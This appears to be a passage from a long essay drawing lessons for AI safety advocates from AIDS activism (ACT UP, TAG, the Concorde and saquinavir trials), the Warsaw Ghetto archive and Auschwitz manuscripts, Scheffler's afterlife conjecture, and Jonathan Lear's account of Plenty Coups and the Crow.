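The activists also changed who could get drugs and who ran the research. In 1989 the government accepted a "parallel track," which let people who could not join a trial take an experimental drug while the trial continued. From 1990 activists sat on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the federal network that tested treatments. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which let it approve a drug based on an early sign such as a rise in CD4 cells, if the company promised to show later that the drug benefited patients. Harrington (2012), in *TAG at 20*, credits ACT UP with winning these concessions. The Bush administration, which wanted less regulation anyway, helped it win accelerated approval.

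### Grief, anger and company

In *Moving Politics*, a history of ACT UP, Gould argues that the movement lasted partly because it changed how its members felt. Gay communities had first responded to the epidemic with nursing, lobbying and candlelit vigils. In June 1986 the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy, which made many people furious. ACT UP repeatedly linked that fury to their grief, so that mourning a friend became a reason to confront the officials who had neglected him.

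The activism was also fun. In April 1990 the Chicago police put close to 150 arrested activists in one large room, where the officer in charge told them to stop kissing and sit "girl-boy-girl-boy." Every so often a member named Ortez Alderson reminded everyone that same-sex kissing was not allowed in the jail, and they all started again. Windy City Times, a Chicago newspaper, quotes one activist's reaction to discovering the movement: "even if we didn't win, I wouldn't be going down alone." Being with other people can give the work meaning even if the cause fails. Most of these recollections come from people who stayed, however, and those who left early might remember the movement differently.

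### The Concorde trial

AZT blocks an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself. In an early trial, the drug reduced deaths over about four months among people already seriously ill. Doctors hoped that taking it earlier would delay the disease. In 1989 researchers stopped an American trial in people without symptoms after about a year, because 2% of those on AZT had developed AIDS, compared with 4% of those on a placebo. US guidelines then recommended AZT for every infected person with a CD4 count below 500.

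*Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) reports on a longer trial in Britain, Ireland and France, in which half of the patients were followed for more than 3.3 years. Researchers randomly assigned 1,749 infected people without symptoms to take AZT at once or to take a placebo and start AZT later. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Patients on the placebo could switch to AZT when they became ill or, from October 1989, if their CD4 counts stayed low. The trial therefore compared early treatment with later treatment, not with no treatment. Before falling ill, patients in the early group spent 81% of their time on AZT, and those in the later group spent 16%.

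| Outcome | AZT at once (877 people) | AZT later (872 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Any HIV-related illness the trial counted, or death, within three years | 29% | 32% |
| Median change in CD4 count at three months | +20 | −9 |
| Total deaths | 96 | 76 |

The differences in survival and illness were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Of the 22 deaths that probably had nothing to do with HIV or AZT, such as overdoses and accidents, 15 were in the early group. The trial showed that a large benefit from early AZT was very unlikely, but it did not show that early AZT killed people.

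Starting AZT early had delayed illness during the first year, but the advantage then disappeared. That explains the American result, since researchers there had stopped their trial while the drug was still helping. CD4 counts stayed about 30 cells higher in the early group for three years, yet those patients did not live longer than the others. This was more disturbing, because activists had spent years fighting for a system that approved drugs based on such counts.

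The trial tested AZT alone, but people later applied its result too broadly. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* lists the trial among the reasons many scientists and activists were wary of early treatment into the 2000s. Better drugs changed when treatment should start, and in 2013 US guidelines stopped using CD4 counts to decide this.

### The summer of 1993

Concorde's first results came out in April 1993, and one of its chairmen presented them in June at the international AIDS conference in Berlin. Harrington, in *Once We Were Warriors*, calls it "the most depressing AIDS conference ever." Researchers there also reported poor results for ddI and ddC, two drugs that work much like AZT. In one trial, patients already taking AZT did no better when they added ddC. The investigators said a subgroup had benefited, and an activist jumped up to ask the speaker how much Roche, which made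 ddC, was paying her to say so. The insult was unfair, but the activists' statistical objection to the subgroup claim was sound, because the trial was not designed to answer questions about subgroups.

That summer ACT UP members carried the embalmed body of Tim Bailey, a fellow member, in a demonstration at the US Capitol. David Kirschenbaum died on 11 July and Jon Greenberg on 12 July. At Greenberg's public funeral in a New York park, a performer stood over the open coffin and sang about dreaming of a cure, to the tune of "Woodstock." The composer Chris DeBlasio, a founding member of TAG, died on 20 July. Jesse Dobson and Andy Zysman, who had both pushed for new research in California, died that autumn.

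Harrington, who was infected, had marched the previous November with the body of another activist, Mark Fisher, to President Bush's campaign headquarters in New York. He recalls that most of the marchers expected to die of AIDS before long but were determined to change the research system so that people infected later would have a better chance. Their work, like Benezet's, had become partly something for others to inherit.

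### Despair and the split

ACT UP required its members to believe that they could save lives, and Gould says this made it hard for anyone to admit to despair. When despair came anyway, the group had no way of dealing with it. Windy City Times (2010), reviewing her book, quotes her regret that members took solidarity for granted in the early years, when they shared the same anger, and so did less to build trust. Despair is hard to separate from the other causes of ACT UP's decline, which included the deaths themselves and the election of Bill Clinton, who seemed more sympathetic. ACT UP/Chicago closed in January 1995. Gould became depressed and thinks many other members did too. The first trial result showing that a new kind of drug could halve the death rate came 13 months after the chapter closed.

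The movement had also divided over tactics. In January 1992 about a dozen members of the Treatment and Data Committee left to found the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG's *Annals of Crisis* blames infighting that was distracting them from research. Epstein adds that the self-taught experts had recreated the gap between experts and laypeople inside their own movement. Many of them were white, well-educated men, and other activists resented their access to officials. Some opposed meeting officials at all. TAG kept protesting while it worked with officials. In February 1993 members of TAG and ACT UP chained themselves to gates and trucks at a Roche plant in New Jersey. Eight days later, Harrington and his colleague Gregg Gonsalves were in Senator Edward Kennedy's office, watching the Senate debate a bill that contained their proposals.

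That bill came out of months that Harrington and Gonsalves spent reading every AIDS grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. They found 18 institutes and divisions spending $800 million a year without a common plan. The new law, which Clinton signed during the Berlin conference, gave one office authority over the money. Gonsalves also interviewed at least thirty leading scientists and called for much more basic research into how HIV causes disease. Earlier, in 1992, Harrington had a lymph node removed for research, and government scientists found it packed with virus, although his CD4 count was still fairly high. He showed slides of it at that year's AIDS conference.

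Basic research was a surprising priority for people who might have only a few years to live, since it could take a decade to produce a drug. But after the Berlin conference, quick trials of more drugs like AZT did not look likely to save them either.

### The quarrel over saquinavir

TAG also began to demand larger and longer trials, which meant criticizing rules that its founders had fought for. In April 1992 Harrington had represented patients at an FDA hearing and voted to approve ddC for use with AZT, although he saw no evidence that it was safe or effective. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, Harrington (2001) explains that he went along with most activists because people with AIDS had so few options. Roche then failed to produce the proof it had promised. In September 1993 TAG opposed full approval of ddC (Treatment Action Group, *TAG at Ten*).

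The next dispute was about Roche's saquinavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. These block a different enzyme than AZT does, one that HIV needs to make infectious new particles. In 1994 Roche planned to seek accelerated approval after a 24-week trial in which only 193 people had taken saquinavir. In June TAG and its allies asked the FDA not to invite the application yet. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) proposed a simple trial comparing two doses with a placebo, in which participants could also take any older drugs they liked. *Protease, inhibited*, an article in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, reported that the proposed trial would enrol up to 18,000 people and last two to five years.

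Other activists were furious. *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) describes an anonymous circular that called TAG a "genocidal, patriarchal elite." Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco treatment group, wanted protease inhibitors approved quickly even if nobody knew how well they worked. Jeff Getty of ACT UP's Golden Gate group said he had expected to have one in his medicine cabinet by November.

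The two sides disagreed partly because they were thinking of patients with different deadlines. Someone with months to live loses little if a drug fails, but may die while waiting for it. Someone with ten years left has more to fear from a weak drug, because HIV that becomes resistant to it may also resist better ones. TAG thought the keenest patients, who came to all the meetings, were speaking for many others who, unlike them, did not want to take a toxic and expensive drug without knowing that it helped.

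Neither side got everything it wanted. POZ's later article *Protease Inhibited* reports that more than 50 groups united to defend accelerated approval and that Roche rejected the huge trial. But Harrington reports that Roche doubled one of its own trials to 3,000 people, and that another company, Abbott, used a trial design TAG had proposed. By November 1995, with more evidence available, TAG joined the rest of the movement in demanding immediate access to saquinavir. Harrington believes the delay spared thousands of people from developing resistance. That is plausible, since Roche had chosen too low a dose, but he is judging his own campaign, and Roche did not apply for approval until August 1995. He also admits that TAG should have consulted other activists before sending its letter.

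### What the activists changed

In February 1996 Abbott announced that its protease inhibitor, ritonavir, had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS who were also taking older drugs. The FDA approved it almost at once. The argument over speed versus evidence had become easier to settle because the drug's effect was strong enough to show up quickly. Merck's indinavir followed within weeks. Doctors began combining three drugs, so that a virus resistant to one was still vulnerable to the others. American death certificates recorded about 43,000 deaths from HIV in 1995, 31,000 in 1996 and 16,500 in 1997.

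Chemists and structural biologists, not activists, designed the protease inhibitors, and companies paid for much of the work. TAG's campaign for basic research came too late to produce these drugs, since saquinavir had already been through its first human trial by mid-1992. The campaign may have helped with later discoveries, such as that of the second molecule HIV uses to enter cells, which led to a new drug in 2007. The activists' strongest claim to credit is for their work on drug testing. If Harrington's account is right, TAG's trial design helped Abbott show clearly and quickly that ritonavir saved lives.

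The activists may also have slowed the search for effective treatment. Harrington himself wrote in 1996 that some of the rules activists had won seemed to be making it harder to get useful information. Several early trials tested drug combinations on people whose virus already resisted AZT, which made combining drugs look less promising than it was. One three-drug combination that worked well in previously untreated people contained no protease inhibitor, so doctors might have found an effective treatment some years sooner.

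No one has a good estimate of how much the activists affected how soon the new drugs arrived, but even a small effect would have been valuable. There were about 26,500 fewer US AIDS deaths in 1997 than in 1995, or roughly 2,200 fewer a month. If the new drugs caused most of that fall, bringing them forward by one month would have postponed something like 2,000 deaths in the United States alone. Harrington benefited, but Sutton, Greenberg and DeBlasio did not. In POZ's *HIV TAG Team*, Harrington said "the whole point" was for survivors to go back to their normal lives, and that many others had done so.

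### What carries over

AI safety writers seem to have drawn little on ACT UP, although their field also debates whether to work inside institutions or protest outside them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares the newer protests with climate campaigns instead.

Mutual care carries over most easily to AI safety work. It depended on other people being there and was worth having whether or not the drugs arrived. Gould's experience suggests that a group also has to let its members say they have lost hope, without treating this as disloyalty.

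Campaigners can also teach themselves to read AI safety research, much of which is public, as Lein learned to read about drugs. But AIDS researchers had to listen partly because they needed patients for their trials, and AI companies do not need campaigners in that way. They do need skilled staff, so a researcher who might refuse to work for them probably has more bargaining power than a well-read protester.

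TAG's willingness to revise a demand is harder to copy, because it meant losing friends. People who campaigned for AI companies' voluntary safety promises face a smaller version of the same choice now that those promises have proved weak. They can defend the promises, or say that they aren't working and ask for something better.

The activists had advantages that AI safety workers lack. Scientists had identified the virus and could count the cells it destroyed, while AI researchers still disagree about what a catastrophe would look like and how likely it is. AIDS patients could describe at hearings what was happening to them. When a drug trial failed, there was time to run a better one, but there may be no second chance with the most dangerous AI systems. When an AIDS activist died, the others could still save other patients, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no one to save.

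## Keeping a record when rescue is not expected

By the summer of 1942, the people who ran a secret archive in the Warsaw Ghetto could save almost no one, and they went on collecting documents anyway. Their work was a form of bearing witness, which means recording a wrong or a disaster so that others can know of it, even if the record cannot stop it. People do this for at least four purposes:

- Warning: to tell anyone who might still intervene.
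- Justice: to give later courts evidence against those responsible.
- Remembrance: to let later generations know who the dead were and how they lived.
- Moral agency: to go on judging and choosing for oneself when somebody else controls nearly everything.

A record can fail at one purpose and still serve another. A report that arrives too late to save anyone may still help convict a murderer, and a diary that nobody reads may have helped its writer get through the winter.

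### Emanuel Ringelblum's archive

The historian Emanuel Ringelblum organized the archive in November 1940, the month the Germans sealed the ghetto. Its members called it Oyneg Shabes, Yiddish for "Sabbath joy," because its committee met on Saturday afternoons. Ringelblum had spent the 1930s organizing relief for poor Jews and persuading ordinary people to collect documents and folklore, so that historians would not have to depend on hostile sources. Colleagues thought of him more as an organizer than as an original thinker. Kassow points out in *Documenting Catastrophe* that more famous Jewish historians would not have organized a collective project like this one.

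About 60 people worked for the archive, including religious Jews, Communists and Zionists. Most had jobs with the ghetto's main relief organization, which gave them an excuse to ask questions in soup kitchens and schools. The organization also paid most of the archive's expenses. Some interviewed refugees in crowded shelters, where they risked catching typhus. Copyists tried to make two or three handwritten copies of each document. Only a few people knew where the papers were, and the Gestapo, the German secret police, never found them.

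Ringelblum told a colleague that nobody could yet know what was important, so they should collect as much as possible and let later historians decide. They kept diaries and official decrees, but also tram tickets, candy wrappers and restaurant menus. In 1941 they began a study of Jewish life under the occupation and planned to cover 80 subjects in 1,600 pages. More than 400 shorter studies described individual towns. Ringelblum urged people to write things down at once, because each new disaster changed how they remembered the one before, so that by late 1942 even the hunger of 1941 seemed like a lost paradise.

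The archive was not neutral. Ringelblum was a Marxist who disliked the Jewish middle class, and Kassow thinks he was not completely fair to the head of the Jewish council that the Germans had set up. But he kept a lot of material that criticized his own relief organization, which starving people sometimes accused of favouring its friends. Anyone who records other people's failures could learn from him to keep criticism of their own side too.

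### How the news reached London

Warning others became urgent in early 1942. At Chełmno, in western Poland, the Germans were killing Jews in vans that filled with exhaust gas, and they made a prisoner named Szlama Ber Winer help bury the bodies. His parents and brother were among the dead. He escaped through a truck window on 19 January and reached Warsaw, as Majchrowska describes in *This is probably the last letter I'm writing to you*. In February the archive's secretary, Hersh Wasser, and his wife Bluma wrote down what he had seen. The archive used his testimony and others' in a report, which it passed to the Polish underground in March.

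The underground used the report almost immediately to write one of its own. *The Ringelblum Archive*, the Jewish Historical Institute's scholarly edition of the papers, says that this version did not go to London until 23 June, and that nobody knows why it was delayed. The Bund, a Jewish socialist party, had already put some of the archive's information into a letter dated 11 May, which a Swedish company's representative in Warsaw got to London by early June.

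On 26 June the BBC announced that the Germans had murdered 700,000 Polish Jews. The Jewish Historical Institute's *June 26, 1942. BBC informs about the extermination of Polish Jews* says the broadcast probably relied mainly on the Bund's material, but members of the archive recognized in it what they already knew. Ynetnews' *How Jewish escapees first exposed Nazi death camps* quotes their claim to have fulfilled "a great historic mission" and perhaps saved hundreds of thousands of people. But Eliyahu Gutkowski, who had helped write the reports, wrote in his diary the next day that the news might stop the killing but was not very likely to.

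Gutkowski was right. Less than four weeks later the Germans began deporting the Jews of Warsaw to the death camp at Treblinka, and by September they had sent more than 300,000. They had already found Winer in another town in April and sent him to his death at Bełżec. The historian Havi Dreifuss told Ynetnews that many people, including Jews, had found the early reports hard to believe. She also distinguished between knowing about the killing, understanding it and being able to act. The archive had done nearly everything a witness can do to warn people, but those who received the warning did not prevent the deportations.

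### What they buried

In the last week of July 1942, the archive's leaders decided to bury everything they had. Israel Lichtenstein, a teacher who looked after the documents, buried them in ten tin boxes under his former school with the help of two former pupils, David Graber and Nahum Grzywacz. *Monday, August 3, 4 p.m.* (Majchrowska, 2019) reprints parts of the testaments that all three added to the boxes.

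Graber, who was 19, wrote that they were burying what they had been "unable to cry and shriek out to the world." He said he would love to see somebody dig the papers up but did not expect to live that long. He also wrote that they could now die in peace. Benjamin Lay had said much the same in 1758, but he had just heard good news. Grzywacz heard that soldiers had blocked off his parents' street. He was going to run and find out how they were, and he asked the reader to remember his name. Lichtenstein wanted people to remember his wife, the painter Gela Seksztajn, and their daughter Margalit. The Forward's *Testifying for the Holocaust* quotes him as saying that Margalit was 20 months old that day and spoke perfect Yiddish.

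The survivors in the ghetto continued the archive, collecting the placards that announced the deportations and interviewing an escapee from Treblinka at length. In September Ringelblum asked the writer Gustawa Jarecka for a report on the deportations, but the Germans took her and her two children away when she had finished only the introduction. In it she wrote that witnesses must throw their record "like a stone under history's wheel." She wanted future readers to understand how such governments arose and to bring the killers to justice. She also believed that writing preserved some of a person's dignity and individuality on the brink of death, a benefit that did not depend on anyone reading it later.

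Members of the archive buried two milk cans of papers in February 1943 and a third cache that April, just before the ghetto uprising. Ringelblum escaped from a labour camp and spent his last months in a crowded bunker in Warsaw, writing about his murdered friends and about relations between Poles and Jews. In March 1944 he wrote to a colleague that if none of them survived, there might be nobody who could find the archive. The Gestapo caught him a few days later. Other prisoners offered to try to get him out of his cell, but he refused because they could not take his wife and son, and the Germans shot the whole family.

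Only three of the 60 survived: Hersh and Bluma Wasser and the journalist Rachel Auerbach. They pressed Jewish leaders to search the ruins, and in September 1946 searchers found the ten tin boxes. Water had damaged many of the papers inside. Construction workers found the milk cans by accident in December 1950. Nobody has found the third cache. Glinter writes in *Weekly Reader* that about 6,000 documents and 35,000 pages survive.

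Of its aims, the archive came closest to achieving remembrance. During the war another Warsaw historian, Yitzhak Schiper, told a fellow prisoner that the murderers might write the history, and that nobody would want to believe the Jews' version. Historians can now describe the ghetto largely from the words of the people who lived there. The archive's members also meant their papers to serve as evidence in court, according to Mémorial de la Shoah's *Alerting the world*. But nobody dug up the first boxes until the main Nuremberg trial was almost over.

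### The manuscripts at Auschwitz-Birkenau

Ringelblum's group had a committee, a budget and several people who knew where the papers were. At Auschwitz-Birkenau, members of the Sonderkommando, or "special squad," had far less reason to think anyone would find what they wrote. They were prisoners, mostly Jews, whom the Germans forced to pull bodies out of the gas chambers and burn them. *Matters of Testimony*, a study of their writings, estimates that about 2,000 men in all served in the squad and about 80 survived.

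Between 1945 and 1980, people found eight caches of documents by five known authors, mostly by chance. Slate (2016) has a short account by the scholars who wrote the study. In 1945, a young doctor found a glass bottle on a heap of ashes with a letter inside from Chaim Herman, a French prisoner, to his wife. Another man dug up an account by Leyb Langfus, a religious judge from a small Polish town, but could not read Yiddish, so he left it in his family's attic until 1970. Of the five authors, only Marcel Nadjary, a Greek, survived the camp, and he died before anyone found his letter.

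Zalmen Gradowski gave the fullest explanation of why he wrote. In *The Czech Transport*, published in English in 1988, he tells whoever finds his text that he does not expect to live and is writing so "that my doomed life may attain some meaning." He names his mother, his wife and other relatives whom the Germans gassed on 8 December 1942. He asks the finder to print their photograph and to cry for them, because he could not do so himself in the camp. He also wants revenge. The Germans killed him in October 1944, when some of the squad revolted.

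Gradowski had asked whoever found his writings to contact people he knew in America. Soviet investigators who received one of his notebooks ignored this request. A Jewish man from the nearby town bought another manuscript and did write to America, but he had so much trouble finding a publisher that he eventually published it himself in 1977.

The manuscripts are good evidence against the claim, made by many Auschwitz survivors, that the men of the squad were brutes or had no feelings. Langfus divided his account of his town's deportation into chapters, although it included the deaths of his wife and son. Zalman Lewental numbered his pages and analysed why the revolt had fallen short of its plans. They chose to write and did it carefully, though writing did not free them from the work the Germans made them do.

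### Samuel Scheffler's afterlife conjecture

Gradowski thought that his life could gain meaning from a stranger who read about it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that most people's lives depend on future people to a similar extent, without their noticing. He calls the survival of other people after one's own death "the afterlife," although he does not believe in the religious kind. In lectures later published as *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, develops the argument from two thought experiments:

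1. Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after you die. You would probably be appalled, even though you would never experience it. So you care about some things other than your own experiences.
2. Many of your projects would also seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher, for instance, would have little reason to continue, because a cure may take decades and its value lies in the patients it will help. Yet the same researcher works happily now, knowing that she may die before anyone finds the cure. The death of everyone else would undermine her work in a way that her own death does not.
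3. Perhaps you are only upset because your family and friends would die early. So suppose instead that humanity becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early, but no more children are born, and the last generation grows old.
4. Scheffler thinks that this too would cause widespread apathy and despair. People would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to do them and care less about them. This prediction is the afterlife conjecture.

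If the conjecture is true, the existence of future strangers matters more to people in some ways than their own survival does. Everyone now alive will die within about a century, and almost nobody treats that as an emergency. Scheffler expects some things to still matter in the infertile world, including relief from severe pain and probably friendship. He is less sure about books, food and music.

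The conjecture is a prediction about how people would feel, and Scheffler admits that nobody can test it. He separates three claims: that people's attitudes depend on their confidence in a human future, that the value of their activities depends on there being one, and that they are justified in caring about those activities only if there is. The conjecture directly supports only the first claim, so it does not show that cancer research or music would actually lose its value. Scheffler finds the other two claims plausible for projects such as curing cancer but is less certain about intellectual work.

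*Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) accepts that people would probably lose heart, but asks how they ought to respond. Some projects would become pointless, but a person might have enough other meaningful things to do that her life as a whole need be no worse. It would still be appropriate for her to lament the end of humanity. On this view, the cancer researcher should grieve and then perhaps spend her time nursing the patients she already has.

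Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, doubts the prediction and argues that plenty of value and meaning might survive in both scenarios. Scheffler had anticipated some similar doubts. One is that the infertile generation would suffer mainly from disappointed expectations, and that people who grew up knowing they were the last would adjust, as everyone adjusts to being mortal. He answers that such people would more likely lack confidence from the start, but he offers no evidence, and his critics have little for the opposite view. Another is that people would despair mainly because nobody would look after them in old age. Scheffler replies more convincingly that the prospect would still be terrible if robots could do the nursing.

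### Does a witness need a reader?

The writers in Warsaw and Birkenau are real examples of something Scheffler could only describe. They worked for readers they did not expect to meet, and their own approaching deaths did not make the work pointless to them. In 1944, Ringelblum worried that nobody would find the papers. But their example does not show what people would do if they expected no readers at all, because these writers assumed that humanity would continue, and Graber and Lichtenstein thought the Jewish people would too.

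The philosopher Avishai Margalit writes about the "moral witness," someone who both sees an evil and suffers from it. According to a summary of his work by the Perpetrator Studies Network, the moral witness addresses their testimony to a moral community that will help preserve the memory. This is true of most witnesses, but it leaves open whether the community has to exist or whether the witness only has to hope that it does.

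The third cache from the Warsaw Ghetto suggests that whether an unread record has value depends on its purpose. The people who buried it did the same work as those who buried the other two, for the same reasons, but it has never been found. So far it has failed as a warning, as evidence and as a memorial. Still, it would be strange to say that its writers showed less courage or integrity than those whose papers were recovered. Keeping a record can be an exercise of moral agency even if nobody reads it, although it may be hard to keep writing without hoping for a reader.

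An AI safety worker who expects human extinction is therefore in a worse position than Graber was. If nobody survives, there will be no trials and nobody to remember the dead. AI systems might still exist and be able to process what people had written. Scheffler considers in a footnote whether nonhuman persons could replace human successors, and thinks they might offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. Leaving a memorial for the systems that had killed everyone seems to offer little consolation, even if those systems were persons.

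A record meant as a warning is different because its readers are alive now. A record of AI companies' promises, their test results and what their staff said in private can affect decisions before any catastrophe. If there is a lesser disaster, investigators will need the same record to find out what happened, and courts may need it to decide who was responsible. Records of near misses are valuable for the same reason, provided somebody writes them before people start to remember the events as having been under control. Even someone who thinks extinction is likely can write for the futures in which people survive to read the record, since it could matter only in those.

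AI safety writers do not seem to have taken Oyneg Shabes as a model. When Akash looked to the Warsaw Ghetto for encouragement, he chose Irena Sendler, who got children out. But people do keep records of AI companies and their products, and the stated purposes are practical:

- The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects reports of harm and near harm from AI systems in use. Its makers compare it to the databases that aviation uses to learn from accidents, and say they want developers to avoid repeating known failures.
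- The OpenAI Files, which two watchdog groups published in 2025, gather documents and former employees' statements about the company's leadership and governance. The groups say that they want to promote responsible governance and ethical leadership, at OpenAI and elsewhere.

Leaked documents have occasionally brought quick results. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within days the company said it would not enforce the terms. Many people had known about the agreements, but the documents made them hard to deny. A researcher's dated notes on a company's changing safety promises could one day be useful in the same way. Like the Chronicle of Current Events in Moscow, they would mainly let other people compare what an institution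 said with what it did.

Keeping these records is nowhere near as dangerous as the work of Ringelblum's colleagues, and the people who keep them are much more likely to see them used. They should still take seriously his habits of writing things down before anyone knows what will matter and including what embarrasses his own side. An archive of broken promises that left out the safety community's mistakes would be less useful to anyone who had to work out what went wrong.

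## Jonathan Lear's radical hope and the Crow nation

The American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear defines radical hope as commitment to a future good that one does not yet have the concepts to describe. His model in *Radical Hope* (2006) is Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow nation in what is now Montana. When Plenty Coups told his life story to a white writer in the late 1920s, he had outlived the way of life in which his achievements made sense. He could not assume, as the archivists of the Warsaw Ghetto could, that his readers would share his ideas of courage, decency and murder.

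### Before and after the buffalo

When Plenty Coups was young, the Crow followed the buffalo and fought other tribes for the land they hunted on. War concerned everyone in the tribe. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits. Baker (2008) points out in *Vulnerabilities of Morality* that even cooking a meal mattered as a way to prepare for hunting or fighting.

Crow men won honour by counting coups, which meant performing certain feats in war and recounting them afterwards. A man might hit an enemy with a coup-stick, take the weapons of an opponent who was still alive, or steal a horse tied up inside an enemy camp. He might also plant the stick in the ground during a battle, and then he had to hold that spot or die. Lear explains that the Crow valued these acts so highly because they moved with the herds and had no fixed border, so their warriors had to make enemies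 recognize one wherever they happened to be. Plenty Coups's Crow name, Alaxchiiaahush, means "many achievements," according to Shuvera's *The Chickadee Dream*.

By the 1850s rival tribes surrounded the Crow, and smallpox and cholera had weakened them. Their most dangerous enemies were the Sioux, who killed one of Plenty Coups's brothers when Plenty Coups was nine. The reference article *Plenty Coups* cites a claim that the Sioux also killed his parents and another brother. The claim comes from a man whose grandfather Plenty Coups had raised. The Crow sided with the United States Army and never lost a battle to it. But hunters destroyed the buffalo herds, and in 1884 the government confined the Crow to a reservation, where it banned war between tribes. The police now treated a young man who took a Sioux horse simply as a thief.

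Plenty Coups told the writer Frank Linderman a great deal about war and horse-stealing but would not talk about his later life. "When the buffalo went away the hearts of my people fell to the ground," he said, and they could not lift them up again. He added, "After this nothing happened." Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman something similar, saying "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand" when she spoke about raising children on the reservation.

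Linderman published his book in 1930 as *American*, later retitled *Plenty-coups: Chief of the Crows*. Plenty Coups was about 80 and spoke through an interpreter. Two Crow men, Coyote-runs and Braided-scalplock, helped him tell the story, according to Blackwell's. The Montana Historical Society calls Linderman absolutely trustworthy and says he always checked his interpreters in sign language. But *Hearing Native Voices*, from the Montana Office of Public Instruction, warns teachers that nineteenth-century translators of Native speeches often had trouble conveying them accurately and sometimes edited or summarized them. Linderman also chose what to print, and he put the famous remark in an author's note at the end.

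A simpler explanation of the remark is that Plenty Coups may just have been declining to go over painful and familiar events, since he went on to say that Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did. He can't have meant that he had done nothing, because he had farmed, testified before Congress several times and led delegations to Washington. Lear knows that the words could express depression, but he asks what would have to be true if Plenty Coups meant them literally. That is a legitimate question for a philosopher. The answer describes something that can happen to people, but it is weaker evidence of what Plenty Coups was thinking.

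### How a way of life stops making sense

Lear's argument comes to roughly this:

1. People understand their own acts through concepts that their way of life supplies. Planting a coup-stick was brave because the Crow and their enemies both knew what it meant.
2. Those concepts depend on shared practices. If the practices end, nobody can perform the acts any more, however hard they try.
3. Every way of life could end like this. People learn to face the dangers their culture knows about, but not the end of the culture itself, which Lear calls its blind spot.
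4. Ordinary hope needs an object. A Crow warrior could hope to beat the Sioux and fear losing to them, but on the reservation he could do neither.
5. Human beings are finite, and the world contains more good than any person or culture understands at one time.
6. Someone whose concepts have collapsed can therefore still commit to the idea that a good life will become possible, and that people will later find the concepts for it.

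Lear illustrates the second step with a woman who orders a buffalo burger. In one version, the waiter tells her that there are no buffalo left. In the other, restaurants no longer exist, so nothing she says could count as ordering. The Crow's situation was like the second version, because a man could still strike a Sioux with a stick, but the act would no longer have counted as anything more than hitting someone.

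In Lear's account, the Crow could still reason about practical matters, such as how to find food or whether to send their children to the white people's schools, but they had lost the larger picture of a good life that had given such decisions a point. Lear calls what remained "cooking-in-order-to-survive."

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that Lear had confused two kinds of loss. Someone whose beloved dies still understands the love and wants it back, while someone who has fallen out of love can no longer see what the attraction was. Dreyfus thought only the second was a true loss of intelligibility, and that both versions of the buffalo burger example were of the first kind, since the customer can feel nostalgic in either. Lear answered in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that he was concerned with practical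 intelligibility, which people overlook when they treat the problem as theoretical. Plenty Coups could explain counting coups to Linderman, but no young man on the reservation could decide what to do by asking how to count one. On this reading, Lear's claim is narrower and easier to believe than it first sounds.

### The chickadee's advice

Plenty Coups said that when he was nine or ten he went alone into the Crazy Mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys did. He dreamed that all the buffalo disappeared into a hole in the ground and that spotted animals, which were cattle, came out in their place. Then a storm flattened a forest, leaving only the tree where the Chickadee lived. A voice said that the Chickadee was "least in strength but strongest of mind" and learned by listening to how others had succeeded or failed.

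The boy reported the dream to the elders. Yellow Bear, the wisest of them, took it to mean that white people would take over the country and the buffalo would disappear for ever. He said that the tribes that had fought the white people had all lost, but that the Crow might keep their lands by listening as the chickadee listens. The elders offered the Crow a way to work out what their life would be like afterwards, though they couldn't yet describe it. This approach came from their own tradition, in which the chickadee already had an honoured place.

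Plenty Coups followed this advice for the rest of his life. He said the Crow had sided with the United States because it was the only course that might save their country, not because they loved the white man or hated the Sioux. He urged young people to get an education: "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." The Crow attorneys he took to Washington in the early twentieth century lobbied successfully to keep large areas of land.

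Lear uses Aristotle to argue that Plenty Coups was brave, though by the old Crow standards a warrior who settled down to farm and lobby hardly was. For Aristotle, courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. The Crow had a "thick" concept of it, tied to particular acts such as holding one's ground beside a planted stick. Lear proposes a "thin" one, the capacity to face danger with a clear view of it and take sensible risks for something good. He sees the change in what Plenty Coups did in 1921, when he laid his coup-stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, near Washington. According to Tucker's (2009) review of *Radical Hope*, Lear thinks that Plenty Coups was still planting the stick rather than surrendering it, and so was protecting Crow territory in the only way left.

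Lear does not claim to know what Plenty Coups intended. His thin concept of courage is also so general that almost any policy could count as courageous, so it needs a further test. In an admiring review, *A Different Kind of Courage*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) argues that real courage requires lucidity, which means asking whether the person was responding to the actual situation or to their own wishes.

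### Sitting Bull and the Ghost Dance

Lear contrasts Plenty Coups with Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, who considered it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. The holy man Wovoka had taught that a ritual called the Ghost Dance would remove the white people and bring back the buffalo. Sitting Bull supported the dance and Plenty Coups opposed it. Lear sees the dance as wishful thinking, because the dancers expected the world to change without taking any practical step to change it. In December 1890 police killed Sitting Bull while trying to arrest him, and two weeks later soldiers killed more than 200 Sioux at Wounded Knee.

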